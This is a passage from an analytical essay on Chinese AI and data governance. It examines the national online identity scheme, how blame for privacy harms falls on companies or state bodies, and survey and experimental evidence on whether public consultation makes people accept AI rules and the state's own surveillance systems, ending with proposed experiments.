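| Other ways to prove identity | Use is voluntary, but government departments have no duty to keep alternatives | Departments and key industries must keep existing or other lawful methods |
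| Equal service | Platforms must not treat people with an online identity worse than others | Platforms must not treat people without one worse than those who have it |
| Use of the data | Only as far as the service needs | Only necessary data, and no use beyond checking identity unless another law or regulation allows it |
| Misconduct | Penalties for breaches of data duties | Also liability for departments that neglect their duties or abuse their powers |

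The second change moved protection against worse service from early adopters, whom the draft had covered, to people who stay out, the group Zhao had worried about. She had also listed the departments whose promotion of the scheme would make it less and less voluntary. In the final version, the article on departments' duties no longer includes promotion and omits the railway and postal authorities, but another article still encourages departments and industries to spread the service.

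We can't tell whether Zhao's vanished essay, the 17,000 comments or an argument between ministries produced these changes. Officials credited expert seminars as well as the public consultation. But removing criticism from public view didn't mean that officials had rejected what the critics asked for. They seem to have been willing to reassure people who feared a compulsory identity, but not to let prominent professors tell the public that the scheme was about control.

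The central design survived, with the police ministry running the service and sharing its supervision with the CAC. In May 2025 *Modern Express*, a Nanjing newspaper, explained that the service can hand over a user's real identity and the logs of their identity checks when the law requires it to help other authorities. About six million people had registered by then. State television advertised the scheme as a way to reduce leaks from private platforms, but did not mention the Shanghai police database, from which a hacker claimed in 2022 to have taken the records of perhaps a billion people.

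Officials have since gone further with new rules on a national "distributed digital identity". Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2026), an advocacy network, warned on 4 December that the rules would probably erode what remains of online anonymity.

### When state bodies take the blame

Chinese authorities allow some blame to fall on the state as well as on companies. Prosecutors bring privacy cases against government offices, though mostly over small matters. In Jiangxi province, prosecutors found that a county agricultural bureau had put the bank accounts, phone numbers and identity numbers of more than a thousand farmers online, and the bureau removed the data. More than half of the eleven cases in the national prosecution service's first set of model privacy cases involved state bodies.

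In most of those cases, however, the office's alleged fault was failing to supervise somebody else. Prosecutors in Zhejiang, for example, urged a market regulator to investigate two companies that had obtained information about pregnant women from hospitals. Even a case against a state body can therefore end up blaming companies. Where state bodies had mishandled data themselves, they had typically published it by accident. Jia found offices disciplined for careless disclosure but not for intrusive surveillance.

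The misuse of Covid health codes in Henan in 2022 was far more serious. Officials in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, gave 1,317 people a red code, which barred them from going almost anywhere, to stop them from coming to the city to protest about their frozen bank deposits. Buyers of unfinished flats alleged that officials had also used red codes to keep them out of hearings.

The scandal counts against a narrow version of the fourth premise, because people attacked the misuse of a state system and the authorities punished officials, not a company. It fits Jia's version well, since he expects the central government to punish local officials and take credit for it. The officials were punished for abusing the codes, and nobody lost their job for deciding that an app should determine who could enter a shopping mall.

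The difference between local officials and companies matters for AI because local police run many of the cameras that people encounter, and city governments buy many of the models. If residents can complain about these systems, a large part of the state's own AI is open to criticism. They can probably complain safely that a particular official misused a system, but it is riskier to argue that the government shouldn't have built it.

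Blaming local officials also protects central leaders only up to a point, because people apparently recognise who made a national policy when it causes them enough hardship. The lockdown protests in late 2022 targeted central leaders as well as local enforcers, and the government abandoned its pandemic policy soon afterwards.

### Companies that earned it

Criticism may focus on firms simply because firms did the harm. In 2018 the state-linked China Consumers Association tested 100 apps and found that 91 collected more data than their services needed. Alibaba's sister company Ant enrolled users in a private credit-scoring scheme without asking them, and had to apologise. When the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi in 2022, it accused Didi of illegally collecting 107 million items of passengers' facial recognition data. The authorities may have had other motives for pursuing Didi, but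 its passengers had reason to object without any prompting from state television.

Criticism of AI companions falls on companies without any steering, because companies make them. In the United States, too, a mother whose son talks to one until three in the morning would blame the company.

But what people know about harm depends partly on who is allowed to look for it. A state-backed association tested those 100 apps and published the result, while the public learned of the Shanghai police leak when a hacker offered the database for sale. If nobody publishes a similar test of police systems, companies will look like the main offenders even when the police are just as careless. Criticism may therefore focus on companies both because the state steers it there and because companies do misbehave, and counting the scandals on each side won't show how much each contributes.

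Recent rules don't fit a simple pattern of harsh treatment for firms and leniency for the state. Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule* discusses the 2025 facial recognition rules alongside the online identity scheme. Its title contrasts tougher rules for private facial recognition with the consolidation of state control, but the facial recognition rules also cover police cameras.

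In July 2026 the CAC opened a draft law on cyberbullying to comment. It covers AI-enabled abuse, as AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026) reports, and platforms could be fined up to 10 million yuan for the gravest failures. That invites people to think about what platforms do wrong. But the draft defines cyberbullying as concentrated or sustained online activity that infringes the rights of individuals or organisations, including their honour, according to Du (2026), in *Internet platforms violating rules may face fines up to 10 million yuan*. If companies count as organisations and the wording survives, an AI firm facing many angry posts could try to use the law against its critics. A government set on directing public anger at companies would be unlikely to want to give them that option.

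## Whether being consulted makes people accept a rule

Even if the CAC's consultations turn complaints toward companies, the claim about AI consultations depends on its fifth premise, that consulting people makes them more willing to accept the rule or the government behind it. The best evidence for this comes from Vietnamese factories. The evidence from Chinese citizens is mixed, and some of it suggests that people who use official channels end up with a lower opinion of those channels.

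### Four kinds of acceptance

"Acceptance" covers at least four attitudes, and a consultation could change one without changing the others. The mother who dislikes the two-hour reminder might think the final rule is fair enough to live by. She might trust the CAC to know what it is doing, or support the rule of the Communist Party. She might also believe that people like her can influence what the government does, which political scientists call political efficacy. But she could be patriotic and think the CAC competent and still see no point in writing to it.

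Legitimacy in the strict sense is closest to the first two. *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* (Malesky and Taussig 2019) distinguishes it from support, loyalty and trust. In the paper, legitimacy concerns whether people accept a ruler's authority to govern and the way the ruler uses that authority. This follows the psychologist Tom Tyler, who holds that people obey an authority they see as legitimate because they feel they ought to, not because they fear punishment or hope for a reward.

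A consultation could raise all four even if the rule's text doesn't change. People may accept an unwelcome rule more readily when they have had a chance to object to it, an idea known as procedural justice. They may also feel that they owe the regulator something for asking their opinion. In a laboratory experiment by Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, which Malesky and Taussig cite, people playing a prisoner's dilemma were more likely to comply with a rule encouraging cooperation after learning that it came from consulting their fellow players. An agency may seem more competent if it asks how a business works. News that the government invites comments may improve its image even among people who never send one.

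Efficacy seems the hardest to raise through an invitation. The invitation can suggest to the mother that her opinion matters, but she will eventually want some sign that it had an effect.

### Twelve hundred factories in Vietnam

Vietnam is also a one-party state, and the law requires its ministries to publish draft regulations for comment, though many do so poorly. Malesky and Taussig worked with the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which gets part of its budget from the state and whose leaders are Party members. The researchers chose a draft labour ministry regulation to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. It would cost firms money, so they had no obvious reason to welcome it.

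The researchers began with 18,701 firms on a tax list and found that more than 11,000 were no longer active. They ended with 2,635 that definitely worked with chemicals, of which 1,200 agreed to take part. Between October 2014 and January 2015, interviewers visited each firm and asked for the chief executive, and they got to see that person 64% of the time.

The researchers randomly assigned the firms to three groups. The 388 control firms watched a video about the chamber's work with government. Another 295 firms received the draft, a summary of 11 important clauses and a video explaining them. The remaining 517 received the same materials, and interviewers also asked them what each clause would cost and how the ministry could improve it. Comparing the last two groups separates the effect of being consulted from the effect of knowing about the rule in advance.

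About a year later the chamber sent chemical safety experts back to the firms to offer free advice on how to comply. By then 830 firms remained in the study, and the three groups had lost firms at similar rates.

Before and after, the researchers asked firms whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. They avoided asking about the Party's authority because they expected people to give the safe answer. Agreement rose from 49.8% to 73.4% among firms that had a chance to comment. It also rose among the others, from 52.4% to 69.2%, perhaps because every firm had received friendly attention from a body close to the state. The consulted firms gained 6.8 points more, but they had started 2.6 points lower, so they finished only 4.2 points ahead.

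What the firms did is more persuasive than what they said. The experts asked to inspect the factory floor, and 38% of firms refused, although the visit was free and supposedly confidential. Firms that had been asked for comments were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to let the experts in. Letting a government-linked inspector look at your chemical store is a real risk, and a polite manager who only wanted to please an interviewer could have stopped at the questionnaire. Giving firms the information without asking for comments had no such effect. (The researchers had not listed access as an outcome in the plan they registered beforehand, which is a reason for a little caution.)

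They also reported that consulted firms complied better, meeting 40% of the relevant clauses on average, against 36% in the control group and 35% in the information group. This difference may simply reflect more firms accepting inspection, because the researchers scored every firm that refused as meeting none of the clauses. Inspected firms met 61% of the clauses on average. If consultation had only led nine more firms in every hundred to accept inspection, it would have raised the average score by about 5.5 points without any firm changing its practices, which is almost exactly the effect they estimated. The researchers acknowledged this problem and showed that the effect disappears if the firms that refused were about as compliant as the rest.

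Hardly any of this depended on influence. In this case, firms responded to being asked even when they had little to say. Only 28% of the consulted firms offered a comment clear enough for the ministry to use, and firms' comments contributed directly to three changes. The estimated effects grew when the researchers excluded the firms that had made usable comments and similar firms in the other groups.

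Still, only 58% of the consulted firms remembered a year later that they had heard of the draft, so it is a little odd to attribute their cooperation to a sense of having helped to write it. They may have kept a vaguer impression that they could talk to these officials.

### Internet users and villagers in China

Truex (2017), in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits*, tested whether just knowing that a consultation channel exists changes how people see the government. In a survey of Chinese internet users, he showed a random subset the National People's Congress's new online portals for public participation. Those who saw the portals were more satisfied with the regime and more likely to feel that the government was responsive. But the effect appeared only among less educated citizens who are normally excluded from politics.

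Malesky and Taussig similarly found that their intervention worked best on small and medium-sized firms, which have little access to officials in Vietnam. An invitation plausibly impresses people more when they rarely get one. People with law degrees may already know about the portals, or have opinions about them that another look won't change.

Yan (2018), in *Where Is the Deliberative Turn Going?*, studied people who had taken part in consultation. The study used 1,097 face-to-face interviews (after weighting), conducted between 2010 and 2014 in villages in Wenling and Yueqing, two neighbouring parts of Zhejiang province. Wenling is famous for public meetings at which residents question officials, and held at least 1,190 between 1996 and 2000. Yueqing is similar in wealth and size but had only the meetings that national law requires.

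Villagers with more experience of consultation thought better of the government on every measure. Experience and trust in local government were both measured on four-point scales, and each extra point of experience was associated with 0.32 more points of trust in Yueqing and 0.23 more in Wenling. It was also associated with 0.31 more points of satisfaction with the progress of democracy in Yueqing and 0.19 more in Wenling. Experienced villagers also trusted the central government more, thought elections fairer and saw less corruption.

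Villagers with experience of consultation were no more likely to feel politically capable or influential, on a measure that included the statement that "people like me" have no influence on government decisions. If Yan's results are right, villagers can come to think more highly of the government without thinking they have any power over it, which is roughly what an authoritarian government would want from a consultation.

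The problem is Yan's measure of experience, which averages four questions. Two ask how often the village holds meetings and how often the respondent attends. The other two ask how often the township government consults villagers and how much regard it pays to their opinions. People who like their township government will probably say both that it pays regard to villagers' opinions and that they trust it, so part of the correlation comes close to measuring the same attitude twice. Satisfied people may also go to more meetings. Yan's survey can't separate these possibilities from a real effect of consultation. Its results also don't represent rural China as a whole, because the researchers chose the most populous villages in selected townships.

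Yan suggests that the results were weaker in Wenling because people value a chance to speak more where such chances are scarce, and also cites Truex's argument that consultation raises expectations that governments can't keep meeting without further reform. Two counties can differ for many reasons, but if novelty matters, the CAC may get less credit for consulting on its tenth AI draft than on its first.

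### People who tried it and were disappointed

Using survey data and online fieldwork in China, Bogs (2026) found evidence in *Participation Disenchants* that when people first take part in politics through official online channels, they become less confident that doing so has any influence. They start out hopeful, but lower their opinion of the government's responsiveness after seeing how the authorities respond.

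Bogs therefore describes a trade-off between information and propaganda. A government that wants to know more about its citizens has to encourage more of them to write in, but those who do learn how little comes of it and become harder to convince that the government listens. On this account, consultation works best as propaganda on citizens who have heard about it but never taken part.

Truex found that knowing a portal exists improves some people's opinion of the government, but those people are probably not its main users. *Public Participation in China's State-Created ICT Spaces* (Rabe, Bondes and colleagues, 2025) reports from a 2021 online survey that a surprisingly large share of Chinese citizens use the state's digital channels for participation. The channels seem to work mainly for younger, technically confident people with higher incomes. Truex's finding was about education, which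 isn't the same as age or income, so the two groups may overlap.

| Study | Who | What they experienced | What went with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malesky and Taussig | Firms in northern Vietnam | A visitor asked for their comments | A better view of regulators, more access for inspectors |
| Truex | Chinese internet users | They saw that portals exist | More satisfaction and a stronger sense of responsiveness, only among less educated, excluded people |
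| Yan | Villagers in Zhejiang | Meetings and consultation by local officials | More trust and satisfaction, no more efficacy |
| Bogs | Users of online channels in China | They took part for the first time | Less belief in their own influence online |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different things. Truex and Bogs come closest to contradicting each other, because both measured whether people think the government responds. But Truex's participants only learned about the portals, whereas Bogs studied people who had used such channels. The villagers in Zhejiang had also taken part, but at meetings where an official may have had to answer them in person.

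Firms also have different reasons to take part. A factory owner will meet the labour inspector again whether or not he comments, so he benefits from knowing that officials understand his business, whereas the mother may never deal with the CAC again. The firms also got much more attention than people who are given only an e-mail address for comments, because the chamber of commerce went to them, explained the draft in a video and took notes.

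### An answer or silence

The Vietnamese experiment can't show what happens when a government consults people and then doesn't respond, because every firm in the consulted group got a response. Three months after the last visit, they all received a report on how the drafters had revised the regulation, with responses to some of the comments. Firms that had made substantive comments also got individual replies.

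To test whether the report itself mattered, the researchers sent it to 97 randomly chosen firms in the information group, which had not been asked for their opinions. It made no detectable difference to access or compliance, but with so few firms they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Because these firms had never commented, the test also could not show how firms that did comment would react to getting no answer. The researchers had hoped to vary the government's responsiveness as well, but too few firms made substantive comments.

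In an earlier paper, *The danger of not listening to firms*, Malesky and Taussig (2017) found that taking part in designing a regulation made firms more likely to comply, but only if they thought the government was responsive to what they said. Firms that didn't think so were even less likely to comply. This is hard to reconcile with the later finding that consultation can work without firms saying anything useful, unless the visit and the report also persuaded the silent firms that the drafters were listening. That seems quite possible, since a firm with no suggestions of its own could see from the report that the drafters had adopted some from other firms.

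Chinese citizens have some reason to expect no response when they comment on a draft law. The legislature is legally required to explain which clauses it amended after a consultation, but Fisman and colleagues note that it rarely discloses the details with the final text. In a small pilot before their experiment on the public security law, they asked 113 people why some citizens don't voice their opinions. The three main answers were that the government would ignore them, that enough other people would comment, and that the law-abiding had nothing to fear from wider police powers.

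### When people hide what they think

All of this assumes that people tell researchers the truth. Preference falsification means expressing a view, in public or in a survey, that one doesn't privately hold. Where it is common, people's answers to direct questions about whether they support the government partly reflect what they think is safe to say.

List experiments, like the one on the police law, try to get around this by hiding each person's view in a count. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 2,000 people support the CAC. She gives a random half of them three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and asks how many are true of them, but not which. The other half get the same three statements plus "I support the work of the CAC". If the first group's average is 1.60 and the second's is 2.25, she estimates support as the difference:

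share who support = average of long list − average of short list = 2.25 − 1.60 = 0.65, or 65%

If 90% of respondents had said yes to a direct question, the researcher would estimate falsification at about 25 percentage points. She cannot tell from an answer of "two" what a respondent thinks of the CAC.

The method is imprecise because the harmless statements add noise. With 1,000 people per list and a standard deviation of one, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. The protection also fails for a critic who owns no bicycle and agrees with nothing else, since an honest "zero" reveals his view. If he says "one" to be safe, the researcher overestimates support.

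Careless answers can push the estimate in the other direction. People who pick a number at random average 1.5 on the short list and 2 on the long one, and that difference of 0.5 is counted as 50% support. If a fifth of respondents did this and 90% of the rest truly supported the CAC, the estimate would fall to 82%. But more than three fifths would have to answer at random to turn 90% into 65%, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

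Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that over 90% of Chinese respondents approved of the Party when asked directly, but 50% to 70% did in list experiments. They regard the list-experiment figures as an upper bound on actual approval and attribute the difference to fear of repression.

Other researchers' estimates of the gap range from small to large, and Hickel collects several of them in *Support for government in China*. Wenfang Tang found trust in the national government only four points lower when people were asked using a list than when they were asked directly. Later studies put trust in national leaders at 62%, confidence in the national government at 66%, and support for the central and local governments at 77% and 67%. These studies measure slightly different things, but most of them point to majority support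 well below what people say openly.

Some evidence suggests that fear is less important. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) measures how much more often people avoid questions about the regime than harmless political questions, which gives a rough estimate of how many prefer to keep quiet. It also cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers when told that a survey was affiliated with the Party. That could mean that they weren't afraid, or that they already assumed the Party could read any survey. Fisman and colleagues' list experiment found little sign that people expected punishment for opposing the police law, but objecting to one clause during a comment period is much milder than opposing the Party.

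A randomised experiment can still be informative when people falsify their views, since both groups may do so equally, but falsification can distort the result. Suppose 60% of people truly support the government and three quarters of the rest pretend to, so that 90% say they do. If a consultation raised true support to 65%, reported support would rise only to about 91%, so a real gain of five points would appear as about one. If the consultation changed no minds but reminded people that officials were paying attention, so that 85% of opponents now pretended, reported support would rise to 94%. Either error could affect Truex's result. Yan's survey has a further problem, because a nervous villager may give falsely positive answers both about whether officials consult him and about whether he trusts them. The interviewers judged most answers reliable, and respondents reported little apprehension,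 but frightened respondents would probably also say they were not apprehensive.

Whether factory managers in Vietnam let inspectors in is especially important evidence, because managers can easily exaggerate their respect for regulators but can't fake admitting an inspector.

### What this means for the CAC's drafts

None of these researchers measured whether consulting people on an AI rule makes them more likely to accept it. Truex studied the legislature's portals, Yan studied village meetings, and Malesky and Taussig studied a regulation on chemicals. Brussee studied the CAC's consultations, but he compared texts and didn't ask anyone whether they accepted the rules. Any estimate of the effect for AI rules is therefore an extrapolation.

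The CAC publishes neither comments nor replies, so people who write to it are in much the same position as Bogs's disappointed participants. The mother may well accept the final rule because she already wanted restrictions on companion apps, but she will probably lose some faith in her own influence.

Far more people will read that the CAC has asked for opinions than will submit one. If these readers react like Truex's respondents, some of the less educated and politically excluded among them will think a little better of the government. The overall effect on public opinion could therefore be positive even if every commenter ended up annoyed. It would probably be small, though, because a notice about "anthropomorphic interaction services" is easy to miss. Annoyed commenters could also sway others, since they include law professors and engineers with large audiences.

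The Vietnamese evidence applies better to companies, particularly those the CAC invites to its closed meetings, where they may get an answer on the spot. But the effect in Vietnam was strongest among small firms with no such access. A six-person start-up that sends its comments to the public address is in a position closer to the mother's than to Baidu's. The CAC could probably win more cooperation from such firms by sending them a short reply.

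Researchers could test this without much difficulty during the next comment period. They could tell a random group of people about the draft, invite another group to comment on it, and arrange for half of those who commented to receive an answer. They could then ask separately about the rule, the CAC, the government and the person's own influence. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% on a direct question would require roughly 1,500 people in each group compared. Detecting the same rise with list experiments would require about 50,000 people in all, so it would be better to measure what people do, as the chamber's inspectors did. For the rule on companion apps, researchers could record whether users stop when the reminder appears.

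## Public support for the state's own AI systems

Suppose the mother comes to accept the CAC's rule on companion apps and thinks better of the CAC for consulting the public. The sixth premise is that her goodwill extends to AI that the state itself uses, such as the police facial recognition camera outside her door.

AI rules could increase a citizen's trust in the government's cameras in two ways. She might conclude that AI is safer now that the government has rules for it, whoever is using it. Or she might conclude that the government is careful with technology, and trust its cameras more without feeling any better about the ones in shops. The rules could also reduce her trust. She may first come to think of AI as dangerous because of a rule against addictive chatbots, and then become more suspicious of the government's cameras.

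### Who should run facial recognition

For *Between security and convenience* (2021), Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel surveyed 6,633 internet users in China, Germany, Britain and the United States in August and September 2019. They asked, "In general, do you accept or oppose the use of facial recognition technology?" They also asked whether people would accept it from different providers. The results exclude the 8% who had never heard of the technology.

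| Country | Accept it in general | From central government | From private companies | From public–private partnerships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | 60% | 17% | 53% |
| Britain | 50% | 47% | 20% | 51% |
| United States | 48% | 35% | 30% | 48% |
| Germany | 38% | 37% | 15% | 58% |

In China, 71% of respondents accepted "private" use of facial recognition and only 51% accepted government use, which seems to contradict the table. Kostka and colleagues think people took private use to mean their own, such as unlocking a phone. If so, Chinese respondents liked using the technology themselves, accepted the government using it, and didn't want companies to run it.

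Consultations on AI can't have created the government's 43-point lead over companies, even though the lead seems to match what the claim about them predicts. The survey took place about two years before the CAC opened its first AI rule to comment, so consultations could only have preserved the lead or added to it.

Distrust of companies was still strong in early 2021. A Beijing newspaper's think tank surveyed 1,515 people, and 87% opposed facial recognition in commercial areas, according to The Star's *Survey* (2021). A rule against intrusive practices by shops would have pleased these people, but it would also have confirmed what they already believed.

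MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) found that the students surveyed rated government surveillance a higher risk than companies' abuse of data, although official media stress the risk from companies. In a later survey of elite students, the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, 31% wanted the government to regulate AI and only 6% were against it. The version of *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that surveillance was these students' greatest concern about AI. Students aren't typical of the public, but these results show that people can want the government to regulate AI and still worry about being watched.

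### Social credit and what people know about it

The best experiment on how information changes support is about social credit systems, which Chinese authorities use to reward and punish people and firms based on their trustworthiness. These systems are only a rough stand-in for AI, because most local ones are data-sharing platforms that make little use of advanced algorithms.

Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, found surprisingly high approval of social credit systems, strongest among wealthier, better-educated and urban people. In this survey, 80% of respondents approved, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved (MERICS, *China's social credit systems are highly popular*). But of the 43% who lived in places with a government pilot, only 11% knew it. Many respondents were therefore approving of an idea without knowingly having experienced the government's version.

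Xu, Kostka and Cao, in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested whether this ignorance affected support for social credit. In 2019 they randomly divided 750 students at three elite universities into four groups. One group read about how social credit keeps order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about how it was used to punish a citizen who had criticised the government. A third read both messages, and the control group read neither.

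Students' average support for China's social credit system was 7.5 out of 10. *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research brief on the study from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that learning of the system's repressive use lowered support by 12%. That is about 0.9 points, so the typical student still supported the system afterwards. Support fell more among students who got their information only from state media. The message about keeping order didn't raise support.

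This last result counts against the sixth premise. If praise for a state system doesn't make people like it more, praise for the government's handling of somebody else's system seems even less likely to. A defender of the premise could reply that the students had already heard the message about order many times, whereas a consultation would be news to them. That is possible, since Xu and colleagues found that only 2.8% of 646 state media items on social credit were negative, and that only one sentence in the whole collection touched on political repression.

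### Cameras, phones and an invented character

Chen and Zhan's *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025) reports a similar experiment on surveillance, run in the spring of 2023 with 2,133 internet users from two panels. Everyone read that cameras and phone tracking help to catch criminals and had helped to control the pandemic. Some also read that the state uses these tools to collect data on citizens' daily lives, some that it uses them to suppress dissent, and some both. The examples of repression were real, including the misuse of health codes against bank depositors.

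| Measure | Average support, from 1 to 4 | Fall after reading about both monitoring and repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in streets and stations | 3.35 | 0.13 (4%) |
| Cameras in housing compounds | 3.30 | 0.18 (5.4%) |
| Tracking of phones' locations | 2.7 | 0.32 (11.6%) |
| Analysis of chats, searches and purchases | 2.2 | 0.28 (12.6%) |

The midpoint of the scale is 2.5, so on average people supported street cameras and opposed having the state read their phones. "Support for state surveillance" is too broad a description of these views. A consultation would meet little opposition to street cameras but a great deal to the state reading phones.

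The table also shows roughly how much news can move opinion. Reading that officials had used cameras to monitor homeowners who were defending their rights lowered support for street cameras by about an eighth of a point. Reading that the CAC had asked for views on chatbots would probably raise support by no more than that.

People seem to react less when the question is about their own government. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka gave 4,507 people in China a story about an invented ordinary person, Xiao Zhang. In some versions, Xiao Zhang discovers that the authorities are recording his or her payments, travel and chats. In others, cameras record everyone in public places. Participants then said how they would feel in Xiao Zhang's position and what they thought of the government's actual digital policies.

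Learning about the personal surveillance worsened people's attitudes to the invented situation more than twice as much as their attitudes to real policy. Learning about public cameras had a smaller effect on attitudes to the invented situation and no clear effect on views of real policy. Guo and Kostka suggest that people either hid their opinion of the government or found ways to justify what it does. People may also have recognized that a story about an invented person is a poor reason to change their minds about a real government.

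If reading about surveillance itself hardly changes people's opinions about real policy, reading good news, such as a rule for companies, will probably not change them much either.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys confirm that Chinese respondents want AI regulated and want the government to do it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China. Agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Respondents also chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Those in China favoured government over company authority and national over international rules.

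The question was about who should regulate police AI, so this result doesn't necessarily show support for its use. Someone who would rather have the government than technology firms write the rules for police cameras may want those rules to be strict. Across the seven countries, trust in government made no difference to whether people wanted regulation.

*International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026) comes closer to the sixth premise. In January 2026, Jungherr and two colleagues asked people in nine countries how appropriate they found six police uses of AI: live facial recognition, border surveillance, monitoring public spaces, searching evidence, identifying suspects from combined data, and predicting crime. The companion paper, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), reports a sample of 1,000 people in each country, including China.

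People who thought AI benefited society were more likely to support police use, and so were people who trusted institutions such as the police. This gives some support to the idea that goodwill could carry over through either attitudes to the technology or trust in its user. But these are only correlations, and the analysis lets only average support vary by country and assumes that trust matters equally in all of them, so it doesn't show what drives opinion in China. Jungherr also puts the most stress on belief in AI's benefits, while a rule on companion apps would mainly affect how risky AI seems.

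*AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) compares attitudes to conventional traffic surveillance, AI surveillance, and AI surveillance that publicly shames offenders. Chinese participants found the AI versions less risky and more acceptable than Europeans and Americans did, though the three regions agreed about conventional surveillance. Overall, participants accepted AI surveillance less than conventional surveillance, and those in all three regions liked public shaming least. Chinese opinion therefore differs on AI specifically, as the technology route requires, but the difference could come from using AI every day as easily as from knowing that the CAC regulates it.

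*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that everyday use builds trust in AI. In its December 2025 survey of 934 people, those who used AI more often and for more purposes trusted it more. However, the survey measured trust in products, and people may have started using a chatbot because they already trusted it.

### What is left for consultation to explain

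Kostka and colleagues attribute much of the support for facial recognition in China to convenience, which does not depend on comment periods. Convenience better explains support for its use in phones and payments than in police cameras, because police cameras do not save people time.

In Chen and Zhan's data, people who worried about their personal safety were more supportive of cameras but less supportive of having the state analyse their phones, perhaps because they saw phone analysis as a threat in itself. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, argues from an experiment on Chinese students that digital surveillance offends people less than surveillance in person because nobody physically intrudes on their private lives. One of Guo and Kostka's interviewees saw no difference between being watched by cameras and by passers-by. A consultation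 on rules for companies would not change these attitudes to state surveillance.

Some respondents may have been afraid to answer frankly. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* found a large gap between open and hidden approval of the Party, and none of the surveys of facial recognition and social credit described here used a list format to hide people's answers. Yet Chen and Zhan's results held up when they adjusted for how often each person avoided political questions. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* reports that Party members are less likely than others to support social credit, which would be odd if people mainly gave the answer that sounds loyal. But members may just feel safer complaining, as well-connected citizens do about public services. If fear does explain part of the support, a consultation could at most change what people are willing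 to say.

Of the explanations for public support, ignorance and state media leave the most room for consultation to play a part. People weren't wholly ignorant, though. *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*, Kostka's FES article on her survey, says that most respondents assumed the intelligence services could get at social credit data anyway. They were hardly worried that the government would misuse it. They seem to have lacked knowledge of repression, which is also the information that lowered support most in Chen and Zhan's experiment.

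A consultation on companion apps gives newspapers a month of stories about what companies do wrong, and none about the police. This could help keep support for the state's own systems high without persuading anyone, an argument similar to Jia's about privacy law. But state media published 646 items on social credit with only one sentence on repression, without needing a comment period, so consultation would add little to a media system that already works.

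Rules on the state's own conduct might do more to raise public support for its AI systems. bidt (2026) describes a German study of 1,250 people in which support for surveillance depended heavily on limits such as judicial orders and restricted access to the data. These limits apply to the police, and most of the CAC's AI rules contain nothing like them. Germans may care more about judicial orders than Chinese respondents do because German courts are independent, so the finding is worth testing in China before anyone relies on it.

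### An experiment on transfer

None of these researchers told people about a consultation on rules for companies and then asked their opinion of the police. An experiment that did this would be fairly cheap.

The draft facial recognition rule of 2023 would suit a survey experiment because it covered both shops and police. Researchers could randomly give each participant one of three short news items. The first would report that the government had invited comments on rules for cameras in shops, the second would report the same for police cameras, and the third would cover something unrelated, such as a new railway line. All participants would then rate the use of facial recognition by the police and by shops.

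Both items on cameras would be true and would concern the same technology, regulator and date. The design also tests the sixth premise where it is most likely to hold. If goodwill doesn't pass from shop cameras to police cameras, it is very unlikely to pass from chatbots to police cameras.

| Result, compared with the railway group | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The shop item raises support for police and shop cameras | Rules make the technology seem safe whoever uses it, and the premise holds |
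| The shop item raises support for police cameras only | Rules for companies make the state seem a trustworthy user, and the premise holds |
| Only the police item raises support for police cameras | Consultation helps the state only when it covers the state's own systems, and the premise fails |
| Neither item changes support for police cameras | Any effect is too small for the experiment to detect |
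| The shop item lowers support for police cameras | News of the rules alerts people to the danger, and consultation backfires |

The police item might also lower support by reminding people of cameras they had stopped noticing. That would give a government a practical reason to consult only on companies, even if the consultation gained it nothing.

Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. One would read about the shop rules with no mention of a public consultation, since people may like the rules themselves rather than being consulted. The other would read about the consultation on companion apps, to test how much goodwill carries over to a different technology. To get franker answers, the researchers could use Guo and Kostka's method and ask about police cameras in an invented city as well as in the participant's own.

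The experiment would have to be large. Detecting a rise in support from 60% to 63% would take about 4,100 people per group. If consultation raised approval of the CAC by five points and a quarter of that carried over to police cameras, the rise would be 1.25 points, and detecting it would take about 24,000 people per group. Few researchers could afford that, but such a small effect would be of little use to a government anyway. The effect on national support would be smaller than in the experiment, because everyone in the experiment would read the news item, while most people in China never hear of a CAC consultation. If one person in ten heard of it, a three-point effect would add 0.3 points to national support.

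Even if consultation doesn't raise support, it might reduce the damage from bad news. To test this, the researchers could have half of each group go on to read about the health-code scandal. If support for police cameras fell less among people who had first read about the shop rules, the consultation would have made them more forgiving of the state. Comparing the groups' support only before people read about the scandal would not reveal this effect.
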